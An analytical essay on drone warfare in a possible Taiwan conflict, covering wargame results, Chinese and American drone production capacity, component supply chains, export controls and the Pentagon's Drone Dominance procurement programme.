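Short-range drones can reach distant targets if something else carries them part of the way. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than 100 attack drones in wooden cabins on trucks, whose Russian drivers didn't know what they were carrying. The drones destroyed bombers at airfields as far as 3,000 miles from Kyiv. Ukrainian government sources said the raid had destroyed about a third of Russia's long-range bombers and cost Moscow $7 billion, according to an essay on QOSHE.

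That raid depended on open roads and surprise. In a war over Taiwan, any ship close enough to launch short-range drones would itself be a target, so the cost of a drone attack should include the price of the ship. A submarine could get closer, but an American attack submarine costs about $4.5 billion and has little room to spare for drones alongside the weapons it already carries. In CSIS's war games, submarines using those weapons did enormous damage to Chinese ships.

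China could also attack with drones hidden in shipping containers. CSIS reports that American bases in Japan and Guam lack hardened aircraft shelters, so this tactic might do more damage to the United States than to China.

Putting the drones on Taiwan before a war starts would be a safer way to shorten the distance. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) recommends that the United States consider this, because delivering them under fire would be risky and would use transport that other forces need. It also warns that the military benefit must be weighed against the political risk. Even ordinary arms sales are late, and Taiwan is waiting for about $32 billion of American weapons.

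### Taiwan's own drones

In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, said, "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape." He planned for masses of drones to delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the plan suits Taiwan better than the United States, because American drones would need more range and would therefore cost more, so there would be fewer of them. Pettyjohn's doubts about cheap drones in the Pacific don't apply to drones launched from Taiwan's beaches.

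In their version, the defense begins about 80 km offshore. Between 80 and 40 km, long-range drones, robot boats and undersea drones attack any ship they meet, because jamming would make it hard to pick out particular ones. Between 40 and 5 km, drones lay sea mines and replace the ones that the Chinese clear. Salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones go after the landing craft, which carry only guns and shoulder-fired missiles. The craft cross the last 5 km in about ten minutes, in waves of about 20 because the beaches are small. FPV drones attack them during the crossing and on the beach.

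By one estimate, China's navy can carry 19,000 troops in a single trip, whereas the Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day. The same Chinese ships would have to cross repeatedly, so a drone that puts one of them out of action for several days prevents every trip that ship would have made in that time.

Bronk agrees with this part of the argument. He writes that hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones could greatly help Taiwan repel a landing.

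Taiwan is far from having large numbers of cheap drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its output at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a target of 180,000 by 2028. Ukraine matches Taiwan's annual output in about a day and a half. Taiwanese drones are expensive to make because manufacturers have to avoid Chinese parts. Taiwan's armed forces did not hold a joint exercise with several types of attack drone until September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push* (2026).

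Taiwan would also find it harder than Ukraine to replace what it lost. Ukraine receives parts by road and rail from its western neighbours, but China would try to cut Taiwan off by sea and air and bomb its factories. So the number of drones Taiwan had in stock on the first day would matter much more than its monthly output. The drone crews would also have to survive an opening Chinese bombardment that Pettyjohn and Campbell don't expect Taiwan to stop.

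Roy (2026), in *How useful are the Ukraine and Iran wars to Taiwan's defence strategy?*, expects Taiwan's 2027 defence budget to focus on drones but warns that they may be hard to adapt to local conditions. For example, strong winds blow through the Taiwan Strait for much of the winter, and small drones cope badly with wind.

### War games

Military planners test ideas about a war across the Pacific in wargames. Teams of experts act for each country and umpires decide what each move achieves, so the results depend heavily on what the umpires believe about the weapons.

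Drones did best in wargames that RAND and the US Air Force ran around 2020, described in The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. David Ochmanek of RAND imagined about 1,000 jet-powered drones over Taiwan and the Strait, never more than 10 km apart and linked by radio. They flew ahead of the crewed fighters, found targets and drew Chinese fire, so that F-35s could attack without switching on their own radar.

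In the Air Force's 2020 game the American side won, but its losses were so heavy that later reports called the victory "pyrrhic". Ochmanek admitted that umpires in another game were sceptical of the "magic" he was invoking, which was fast drones with small radar signatures that worked alongside crewed aircraft. A US general involved said that drones launched from Taiwan could be small and cheap enough for the Air Force to buy hundreds. The games therefore support buying cheap drones, but in numbers that American factories could produce.

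The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. Most games covered three to four weeks of fighting, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of people.

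In several CSIS war games, the Americans ran out of some long-range missiles within the first week, and Taiwan used up its anti-ship cruise missiles after about a week. Running out this quickly favours whoever has stockpiled the most. The games end too early to show what factories could add in later months.

China could blockade Taiwan instead of invading. In the scenario for CSIS's *Lights Out?*, a series of 26 war games, Chinese coast guard and militia vessels start boarding merchant ships bound for Taiwan. A blockade would make Taiwan's short-range drones less useful, because the Chinese ships could stay well away from the beaches.

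The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, ran a war game with a similar opening to test undersea drones that can travel over 1,000 km. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) reports on the game, which three teams played over two days in November 2025. China began by forcing ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to stop for inspection on the mainland. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel and then exploded, and China declared a full blockade. By the third turn, the United States and China were fighting, and China had warned that it had deployed part of its nuclear forces.

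In the Taiwan Strait, which is shallow and narrow, the Chinese destroyed the undersea drones faster than replacements could arrive through its two ends. Building more would not have helped much, because the passages limited supply more than the factories did. In the wider Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, swarms of the same drones sank Chinese warships. Garlauskas concludes that the drones would be useful but not decisive.

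That conclusion rests on guesses about weapons that nobody has yet used in combat. The umpires assumed that the drones' small warheads would do little damage to large ships. The leader of the American team later thought this undervalued the drones, since many of them together could act as a moving minefield. The leader of the Chinese team pointed out that even with better warheads, undersea drones couldn't reach most of China's missiles and aircraft, which would attack from the mainland.

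CNAS also ran a tabletop exercise for *Swarms over the Strait* to work out new ways of using drones, not to see who would win. CNAS concluded that drones alone would not win the war for the United States, and that China was better placed to use them than either the United States or Taiwan because it already had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap ones.

### What China buys

Bronk also cites China's own military purchases as evidence. China has the world's largest drone industry, yet its armed forces put most of their effort into crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles. By 2030 they should have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters. They already fly about 60 modern radar planes, which direct air battles from a distance, while the US Air Force has 16 worn-out ones. If China's generals expected drones to decide the war, they could easily have bought more drones and fewer ships.

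This is good evidence against Smith's claim that every military not built around drones is obsolete, but weaker evidence that drones won't matter. China would be the invader, and an invader needs ships to carry troops across the water, however good the defender's drones are. Warships also take years to build and small drones take days, so a country with huge drone factories can sensibly buy warships first.

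China's armed forces are preparing to use drones as well. Their journals describe research, tests and exercises with drone swarms for an invasion of Taiwan, according to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025). Chinese specialists are studying how both sides use drones in Ukraine.

Even if Bronk is right, China's factories remain a problem for the United States. He recommends producing far more missiles, fighters and submarines, and China is already ahead in some of these. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* says that China vastly outproduces the United States in long-range precision weapons and mines as well as attritable drones. Bronk's argument therefore weakens the case for cheap drones much more than the case for industrial capacity.

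### Shorter distances

China faces much shorter distances than the United States does. A drone with the LUCAS's range, launched from the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan, can reach any part of the island. The table shows how the balance changes with distance.

| Where | Distance | Who gains most from cheap drones |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's beaches and coastal waters | up to 80 km | Taiwan, if it has stockpiled enough |
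| Chinese coast to Taiwan | from about 130 km | China |
| Chinese coast to Okinawa | about 700 km | China, because air bases can't move |
| Guam to Taiwan | about 2,700 km | neither side |
| NATO and Russia | shared land border | Russia at first |
| India and China | shared land border | China |

Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, expect China to use drones against Taiwan on a scale never seen before. They think China's factories would help it most in a long war. The same drones could threaten American bases in Japan. Ukraine's $55,000 FP-1 has more than twice the range needed to reach Okinawa from the Chinese coast. The United States would have to defend those bases against cheap drones, whatever weapons it bought for its own attacks.

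A war on NATO's border with Russia would most resemble the war in Ukraine. FPV drones would be in range from the first hour, and Russia would start out producing millions of drones a year, with thousands of experienced pilots. NATO would have stronger air forces and could draw on Ukraine's experience. Two American analysts, Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, want the allies on that border and Taiwan to fill the air above their territory with drones, missiles and guns, so that no attacker can fly freely. Lee replies that this approach has not stopped Russia from occupying part of Ukraine. But it has helped Ukraine to keep fighting, and Lee accepts that a similar defence might help Taiwan make an invasion long and bloody.

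India and China face each other along roughly 3,500 km of disputed mountain border, where many positions are within range of the other side's FPV drones. Thin air gives rotors less lift and cold drains batteries, so small drones carry less and fly for less time there. Both armies have these problems, but China has an advantage in supply because Indian drone makers have bought many of their parts from Chinese companies, and a war would immediately cut off those deliveries.

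## Who makes drones and what they are made from

Indian drone makers buy Chinese parts, and Ukraine and Russia rely on them too, so a count of finished drones by country understates China's role in production.

### Output today

Denain and Rivière (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world built about 16 million drones in 2025. Official figures for Ukraine and Russia add up to about 8 million for the same year. If both counts are right and cover the same kinds of drone, the two countries assembled about half of the world's output.

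*Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a RUSI study that draws on interviews with 18 experts, puts China's share of the world market for multirotor drones and their parts at about 80 per cent. Multirotors have several propellers and can hover. DJI, the market leader, sells to civilians, but Ukrainian soldiers have flown its drones since the first weeks of the invasion.

The United States builds far fewer drones. American Affairs' *No Solvency, No Security* cites a Pentagon estimate that the country can build 100,000 a year. Tollast found that the three leading American makers of multirotors were together building about 48,000 a year in mid-2025.

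The Pentagon is trying to raise US drone production with a four-stage competition called Drone Dominance. It has about $1.1 billion and aims to buy some 250,000 drones by the end of 2027, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a Bloomberg feature. At the rate Ukraine claims, its factories build that many in nine days. In the first stage, 11 companies shared $150 million for 30,000 drones, or $5,000 per drone, and only three had delivered their full orders by mid-September.

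### How many China could build in a war

Estimates of China's wartime capacity vary by a factor of more than 600. The table lists three of them beside Denain and Rivière's figures for the whole world.

| Source | Drones per year | Multiple of world output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, China | 6 million (500,000 a month) | 0.4 |
| Denain and Rivière, world in late 2030, "achievable" | 100–200 million | 6–13 |
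| Denain and Rivière, world in late 2030, "ambitious" | 300–500 million | 19–31 |
| Feldmann and Keselman, China | 1 billion | about 60 |
| Azhnyuk, China | 4 billion | 250 |

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, thinks China could quickly reach 500,000 drones a month. Ukraine already claims to make more than 800,000 a month with Chinese parts, so 500,000 is too low to be China's limit and is probably the rate for the first months of a switch to military production.

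In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) calculate that China's civilian factories could retool in under a year and then build one billion armed drones annually, using less than 1 per cent of the country's assembly capacity and less than 5 per cent of its battery output. Martin Feldmann founded an advanced manufacturing company and Gene Keselman teaches at MIT. The American Affairs essay, by an executive at the arms maker Anduril, repeats the one billion figure and cites their article, so it adds no independent support.

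Denain and Rivière estimate that batteries for a billion drones would take less than 5 per cent of China's output, which doesn't fit their other numbers. They put those batteries at 0.25 terawatt-hours, or 250 watt-hours per drone. China would have to make more than 5 terawatt-hours a year for the share to be that low, but they put the whole world's output at 2. A billion drones would take about an eighth of the world's annual output. China could probably spare that many batteries in a war, but its car industry would slow down. The calculation also leaves out warheads. A billion drones carrying one kilogram of explosive each would need a million tonnes of it.

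Denain and Rivière imagine a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027 and ask how many drones the world could be building three years later. They think a billion a year would be hard, mainly because makers would have to expand propeller production enormously. Feldmann and Keselman instead ask how much of China's general industrial capacity a billion drones would occupy. Spare capacity in car plants wouldn't help unless someone also made four billion propellers a year.

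Azhnyuk's figure of 4 billion drones looks like a round multiple, since it is exactly a thousand times the 4 million FPV drones Azhnyuk gives for Ukraine's 2025 output. At 250 watt-hours each, 4 billion drones would use half of the world's batteries.

China could therefore probably build several million drones a year at first and perhaps hundreds of millions after two or three years. Even 6 million a year is 60 times the Pentagon's estimate of American capacity, so China's capacity is far larger whichever figure is right. The higher figures matter only if China can also find enough pilots, or software to replace them.

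### Inside a small drone

An FPV drone has about ten main parts, by Feldmann and Keselman's count, compared with 30,000 in a car. American car plants assemble some 300 billion parts a year. Feldmann and Keselman say that assembling a billion drones would take about 1 per cent of that capacity. Their own figures give about 3 per cent, but even then assembly is clearly less of a difficulty than supplying the parts.

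Most FPV drones have four electric motors, one for each propeller. Each motor contains 5 to 15 grams of neodymium-iron-boron magnets, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. The magnets are so strong for their weight that a small motor can change speed almost instantly, which makes the drone agile. China makes most of these magnets. Even when another country mines the neodymium, a rare-earth metal, China usually processes it, because high capital and environmental costs drove that work out of other countries two decades ago.

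But a million four-motor drones need only 20 to 60 tonnes of magnets. Tollast expected European factories to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025, enough for at least 33 million drones, but the first orders were for carmakers. A government at war could put drones ahead of cars if its magnet makers could get neodymium from outside China. One of Tollast's interviewees said that magnets made with it would cost ten times as much. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they are much weaker, so the motor has to be heavier and the drone carries less or flies for less time.

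A hobbyist can wind a motor. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the difficulty is making 10,000 identical ones at a low price. The Kyiv Independent reports that the Ukrainian company Motor-G needed seven months to build a prototype and a year and a half to reach mass production. It now makes nearly 100,000 motors a month, enough for about 25,000 drones. By Tollast's figure, Ukraine aimed to buy about 15 times as many FPV drones in 2025, or 375,000 a month. Feldmann and Keselman think that American firms could make motors entirely from domestic parts within a year for about $30 each. The four motors for one drone would then cost about $120, roughly a quarter of the price of a whole Ukrainian FPV drone.

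For batteries, the United States is short of refined materials more than of cell factories. China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 per cent of the graphite used in battery electrodes, according to CSIS. Feldmann and Keselman call batteries an Achilles' heel for the United States, yet they expected American plants to have 0.8 terawatt-hours of annual capacity in 2026. Ten million drones would need about 0.3 per cent of that. American companies such as Amprius and Lyten are exploring other chemistries, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Lithium-iron-phosphate cells need no nickel or cobalt, but they still need lithium and graphite, and they store less energy per kilogram, which shortens a drone's range.

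American companies also depend on Chinese propellers, according to Kommersant, although most small propellers are moulded plastic and other countries could make them with no loss of performance. The same is true of frames. Feldmann and Keselman estimate that a billion plastic airframes of about a pound (450 grams) each would use less than 1 per cent of America's plastics output. Propellers could still run short if drone production expanded suddenly, because nobody has yet needed billions of them.

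The flight controller is the circuit board that reads the drone's sensors and the pilot's commands and works out how fast each motor should turn. The Chinese firm SpeedyBee dominated the Ukrainian market until Ukrainians began assembling their own boards, some of which closely resemble SpeedyBee's. The chips on these boards are old technology that several countries can make. STMicroelectronics, a European company, designs the processor that one professional described to Tollast as "industry standard". But the company has expanded production in China to keep costs down, and the Chinese firm ArteryTek sells a comparable chip. Buyers often can't tell where a chip comes from. In a 2024 survey, 44 per cent of 200 American companies could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

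Daylight cameras are among the easier electronic parts to replace, because the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year. Japan's Sony supplies cameras for drones that meet American rules against Chinese parts, and is moving 90 per cent of its camera production from China to Thailand. Thermal cameras, which pilots use to find people and vehicles at night, are harder to replace because their lenses use germanium, a metal whose supply China dominates. Ukraine makes its own thermal camera for FPV drones, the Kurbas-256, but its image has about 49,000 pixels, against 328,000 for the thermal camera on DJI's Mavic 3T, so the pilot may have to fly closer to recognise a target.

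A drone also needs radios to receive commands and send back video. Ukrainian developers have adapted ExpressLRS, a free, open-source system for the command link, to use more frequencies and so avoid jamming. The chips that transmit video are a greater problem because the cheap ones are Chinese.

The table shows what buyers pay to avoid Chinese products. Most of the prices come from Tollast. American Affairs' *Drone Policy in the U.S. and Ukraine* reports the range for government drones, which comes from a complaint by the US Department of the Interior. The last row compares the Pentagon's first order with a typical Ukrainian FPV drone.

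| Product | Chinese, or with Chinese parts | Alternative | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and speed controllers | $70 | more than $180 | 2.6 |
| Quadcopter with thermal camera, 2022 | about $5,000 | $14,800 | 3 |
| Magnets for motors | – | – | about 10 |
| Video transmission chips | – | – | up to 10 |
| Government survey drones | – | – | 8–14 |
| Small attack drones | $500 | $5,000 | 10 |

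Some of the extra money buys a better machine. The American Golden Eagle, the $14,800 quadcopter, has a rugged body and strongly encrypted radio links. But an army that expects to lose thousands of drones a day may prefer three ordinary ones for the same price.

### Why civilian industry matters

Smith uses the phrase "electric tech stack" for the batteries, electric motors and power electronics that electric cars, drones and many other machines share. According to an article in Asia Times, better batteries, magnets and chips made the drone revolution possible. Smith argues that a country that gives up making electric cars also gives up the suppliers it would need to make drones.

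Drones alone could not support the industry that makes their batteries and cameras. If each drone built in 2025 had a 250 watt-hour battery and one camera, drones would have used about 0.2 per cent of the world's batteries that year and a similar share of its cameras. Buyers of cars and phones pay for the factories in peacetime, and a government can redirect part of the output in a war.

Civilian sales also make parts cheaper. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Analysts have since applied Wright's law to many other products. In symbols, the cost of the nth unit is

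c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

where b measures how fast the maker learns. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, b is about 0.32.

*War Department Asks Industry to Make More Than 300K Drones, Quickly, Cheaply* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) reports that, under its plans for Drone Dominance, the Pentagon expected the price of a drone to fall from $5,000 to about $2,300 as it ordered more than 300,000. If $5,000 is the price after 30,000 drones and $2,300 the price after 300,000, total output doubles 3.3 times in between, and each doubling cuts the price by about 21 per cent. At that rate, reaching Ukraine's price of $500 would take another 6.5 doublings, by which point American companies would have built about 28 million drones. That would take 280 years at 100,000 a year.

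Wright's law also applies to each part, so a drone maker benefits from its suppliers' experience. A factory that has already made a billion motors for toys and appliances can sell cheap motors to a drone company from the first day. Chinese drone makers have this advantage for almost every part. American makers can have it where there is a large civilian supplier, and Feldmann and Keselman suggest that Magna, which makes millions of car cameras in Michigan, could divert some to drones.

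Learning explains only part of China's low prices. American Affairs' history of the industry cites a US Department of Homeland Security report that DJI cut prices by as much as 70 per cent in 2016. That year 3D Robotics, DJI's main American rival, stopped making drones. The same article argues that Chinese state money allowed DJI to undercut its competitors. When rivals close, their suppliers lose customers, so a price war over hobby drones can weaken a country's ability to build military ones.

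### Export controls

China has used its position as a supplier several times. It began restricting exports of drone technology in September 2023 and restricted graphite exports the same year. In December 2024 it withheld batteries from Skydio, one of the largest American drone makers.

In August 2026 China began reviewing case by case every export to the United States of drones, key parts and related technology on its control list. American buyers can no longer use simplified licences, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). Wu and Leung (2026) explain in *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* that China was responding partly to an American ban on importing Chinese drones. Washington had also added 43 Chinese companies to a list that bars goods made with forced labour.

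A second set of rules took effect on 18 November 2026 and applies to exports in general. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, lists items that now need authorisation:

- autopilots designed specially for drones
- drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more
- aircraft engines designed for drones with a continuous power above 16 kilowatts, and small jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust
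- radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten of the restricted drones.

Exporters can use a quicker procedure for drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can take off in strong wind. Most FPV drones fly for less than 30 minutes, and Chen's list doesn't mention small electric motors, batteries or cameras. The new rules therefore restrict long-range drones and swarms more than FPV drones, unless officials count ordinary flight controllers as autopilots. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised to approve licence applications that meet its conditions. Officials can still delay or refuse applications.

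Controls on rare earths affected a wider group of buyers. By late 2025 much of the Western aviation and defence industry was struggling for supplies, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Beijing then promised to suspend key export restrictions, but Stéphane Séjourné, the European Commission's vice-president for industry, warned that Europe had to "up its game" on reducing its dependence. Germanium has also been hard to get, and one of Tollast's interviewees described a North American maker of thermal cameras that was having major difficulty.

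Such controls have disrupted production in wartime Ukraine. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes prices tripling overnight and production lines stopping for lack of parts worth pennies. Russia has had easier access to Chinese supplies. In the first half of 2024, China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases, according to Tollast. Ukrainian buyers of Chinese fibre-optic cable have also lost agreed deals to higher Russian bids.

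ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* estimates that Ukraine now does the final assembly of 99 per cent of its drones. But only 5 per cent of Ukrainian defence firms say they use no Chinese components, according to Russia Matters' *Chinese Drone Tech Fuels Both Sides of Russia-Ukraine War* (2025). Radio Svoboda's *Дронова війна України оголила незручну залежність від Китаю* reports that Ukraine still depended heavily on Chinese parts in August 2026.

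Yet Ukraine's output has grown more than tenfold since 2023. Resellers in other countries and new Ukrainian factories have helped fill the gaps, so the controls have delayed drones and made them more expensive but have not stopped production. Skydio has also recovered and plans to invest $3.5 billion in American manufacturing over five years, according to CEPA. But China would have much stronger reasons to stop resellers if it were at war itself, and a blockade or fighting at sea could interrupt trade whatever the licensing rules.

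### What China needs from others

China also depends on other countries, though more for advanced drones than for simple ones. Chinese factories can make the basic processors in an FPV drone. The computers for automatic targeting are harder to make, and Tollast credits Nvidia's most powerful boards with making such targeting more accessible. China has a cheaper alternative in the Orange Pi, a small computer that has been found on Russian FPV drones. According to CSIS, the best infrared detectors use specialised semiconductors that only a handful of Western plants make.

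The Anduril executive argues in American Affairs that software is America's main advantage, since the United States leads in programmers, computing power and most branches of AI. Anduril sells weapons that rely on software, so the argument suits its business. It still deserves weight, because software that lets one pilot control many drones would raise the number that can fight at once. But a lead in simpler software may not last long. By one account, users in the war in Ukraine modified DJI's built-in software 40 times in two years.

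Chinese manufacturers also need foreign customers. DJI drones made up half of commercial drone purchases in the United States by 2016, and the American import ban threatens those sales. Each new Chinese export restriction gives other buyers a reason to invest in alternatives, as Motor-G and Skydio have done. The November rules include a quicker procedure for ordinary drones, which suggests that Beijing wants to protect its exports.

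This dependence gives China a reason for restraint in peacetime, but it would matter less in a war. A Chinese factory that lost its foreign customers could fill military orders instead, while an American factory without magnets would have to wait for a new supplier.

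## Whether there would be time to catch up

The effect of an American drone factory having to wait for new suppliers would depend on how long the war lasted and how fast output could grow in the meantime. In the production example, the weaker producer still had four fifths as many units as its rival after 30 days but none by day 141. A larger stockpile is therefore an advantage in a short war, but a higher replacement rate matters more as the war goes on.

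### How long the war might last

A war over Taiwan might be short. According to *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition*, an article in a journal of the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy association, American forces would use up their precision munitions in eight days of fighting, and the war could be over in days or weeks. An invasion by sea also tends to succeed or fail early. If Taiwan sank most of the landing ships in the first weeks, China would need much longer than a few months to replace them. The American and Chinese governments would also have reason to end the war quickly, because both would be losing a great deal of trade and would fear nuclear escalation.

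Armies that run out of their best weapons often keep fighting with whatever they can get. The armies of 1914 ran short of shells within months and fought for another four years. Neither the United States nor China could occupy the other, so neither could force a surrender. China could turn to a blockade if it lost an invasion fleet, since it could still have its factories. The United States could keep fighting from Japan and Guam even if it failed to defend Taiwan. Wars can also last longer than planned. Russia expected to take Kyiv in days and was still fighting in Ukraine years later.

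Political scientists often explain how long wars last by treating them as a kind of bargaining. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, and the war ends once both expect much the same outcome and each trusts the other to keep to a settlement. In 1991 Iraq's army collapsed so quickly that the likely outcome was soon clear to both sides. A war over Taiwan could easily last longer, because once the first stocks of weapons were gone, the outcome would depend on future production, which is hard to judge in advance. China could count on its factories and the United States on its allies and submarines, so both could have reasons to fight on. A settlement would also be hard to trust, because a ceasefire would give China time to rebuild its fleet. The theory is a poor forecasting tool, though, since outsiders can't measure what each government privately expects.

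A war can also stop and start again, as the one with Iran did. Each round of fighting was short, but the United States had not refilled its interceptor stocks when the strikes resumed, so production still mattered.

A country can also begin to catch up before it is at war. American industry began to mobilise 18 to 24 months before the United States entered the Second World War, helped by programmes such as Lend-Lease, which supplied weapons to Britain.

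### How fast output can grow

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a sudden rise in demand made manufacturers of complex goods expand quickly. For each, they compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock. The last column below adds how long a country growing at the faster rate would take to multiply its output by 60. The Pentagon estimates American capacity at 100,000 drones a year, and Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for China is 60 times that, 6 million. If output multiplies by m every year, the time needed is ln 60 / ln m years.

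| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Years to grow sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 2.7 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 2.7 |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 4.0 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 6.3 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 7.7 |
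| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 14.7 |

Even at the fastest rate in the table, the United States would need more than two and a half years to close the gap if Chinese output stayed at 6 million. If China doubled its output every year while US output grew at the fighter-aircraft rate, catching up would take about twelve years.

The FPV figure looks far too low for the countries at war. Ukraine's reported output of all drones rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.2 times a year, and deliveries to Russia's forces rose more than tenfold in a single year. The world rate of 1.32 is close to Denain and Rivière's estimate of growth for all drones, so the row probably includes many civilian drones. Growing sixtyfold at Ukraine's rate would take about five years. Ukraine and Russia also relied on Chinese parts to increase production this fast, and the United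 States couldn't buy those parts in a war with China.

Synthetic rubber is the closest parallel to building an American magnet industry. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber, and the government paid to build a synthetic rubber industry almost from scratch. That took four years, even with wartime urgency and plenty of money, and a magnet industry might take as long.

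A new factory takes two years or more to build in most Western countries. A comparable one in China usually takes ten to twelve months, and can open in six to nine if money is no object. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months, and Ford switched its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten. Drone assembly can start sooner because it can be done in workshops, as it was at first in Ukraine. Workshops can't make magnets and battery cells in large quantities, so these parts are more likely to limit how fast production can grow.

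The next table combines production growth with the length of the war. It assumes that the United States starts at 100,000 drones a year and grows at the fighter-aircraft rate from the first day, with no delay for new factories, and that China builds a steady 500,000 a month. The last column shows how much of the American supply would come from a stockpile of 250,000 drones bought beforehand.

| Length of war | American output | Chinese output | Share of American drones from the stockpile |
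|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9,000 | 500,000 | 97% |
| 6 months | 65,000 | 3 million | 79% |
| 1 year | 175,000 | 6 million | 59% |
| 2 years | 660,000 | 12 million | 27% |
| 3 years | 2 million | 18 million | 11% |

In a war of a year or less, most American drones would have been built in peacetime. Mobilising before the war would increase the supply more than anything done after it began. If drone output grew at the fighter-aircraft rate, mobilising 18 to 24 months early would multiply it by 4.7 to 7.8 by the first day of fighting.

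The total number of drones is a poor measure of how many could reach the fighting. Forces in Guam would need long-range drones, which the United States has been buying in much smaller numbers. The Pentagon delivered just over 1,300 one-way attack drones to its Middle East command in 2026, according to the release in Newsroom America. Iran launched about that many in the first nine days of the war.

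### The Pentagon's live test

Drone Dominance, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched in July 2025, is the best available evidence on how quickly American industry can respond. In each of its four rounds, which the Pentagon calls Gauntlets, soldiers and marines fly the competing drones on set missions, and the firms with the best scores win orders. Written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee described the first order as a way to pool demand so that firms would have a reason to invest. Officials also wanted the rounds to expose shortages of motors, batteries and radios, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

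The first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program fell behind schedule. It was held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026, and the 11 winners had about five months to deliver. By June they had shipped 2,960 drones, 2,400 of them from one company, Neros, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). By 25 August they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 due, or 60 per cent. Only three firms had finished by then, and no others had by mid-September. Hegseth had wanted every squad to have small attack drones by the end of September.

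Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames the delay mainly on a shortage of parts. American law bars the firms from using Chinese components, and almost all the firms were short of legal motors, batteries, chips, sensors, speed controllers or navigation systems. Officials expected a shortage and hoped it would persuade suppliers to expand. Neros, which had specialised in mass production early, received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones.

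Delivered drones aren't always ready for use, either. Three of the firms had delivered drones that the Pentagon listed as still awaiting inspection, and none had been formally accepted. Roblin can't tell whether inspectors had found faults or were just slow.

The first-round winner was Skycutter, a British firm that worked with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), so it could build the first order in less than a week. But its ordinary drones contain Chinese parts, and the two companies had to remove these from the design for the competition. SkyFall therefore knows how to assemble drones quickly, which is not the skill American industry lacks most.

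### Counting the orders

Reports give different figures for the size of the first order because some describe the plan and others the contracts. The plan was to buy 30,000 drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* says winners were promised "up to" that number, and later news stories often treat the plan as an order. The Pentagon's tracker showed orders for 20,000 drones from ten firms in June and 22,320 from eleven firms in August. The extra 2,320 is about the size of one firm's contract and is probably the order for Perennial Autonomy, which replaced the third-placed company, Napatree, after June.

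The programme's overall target has also changed. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion, with orders rising to 150,000 in the last round and the price falling to $2,300. By June 2026 the goal was "more than 200,000" by 2027 at a target price of about $3,000, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. In October Bloomberg put the total at about 250,000 for $1.1 billion. The average budget per drone has therefore risen from roughly $2,900 under the original plan to $4,400 now, though some of the money may pay for testing and warheads.

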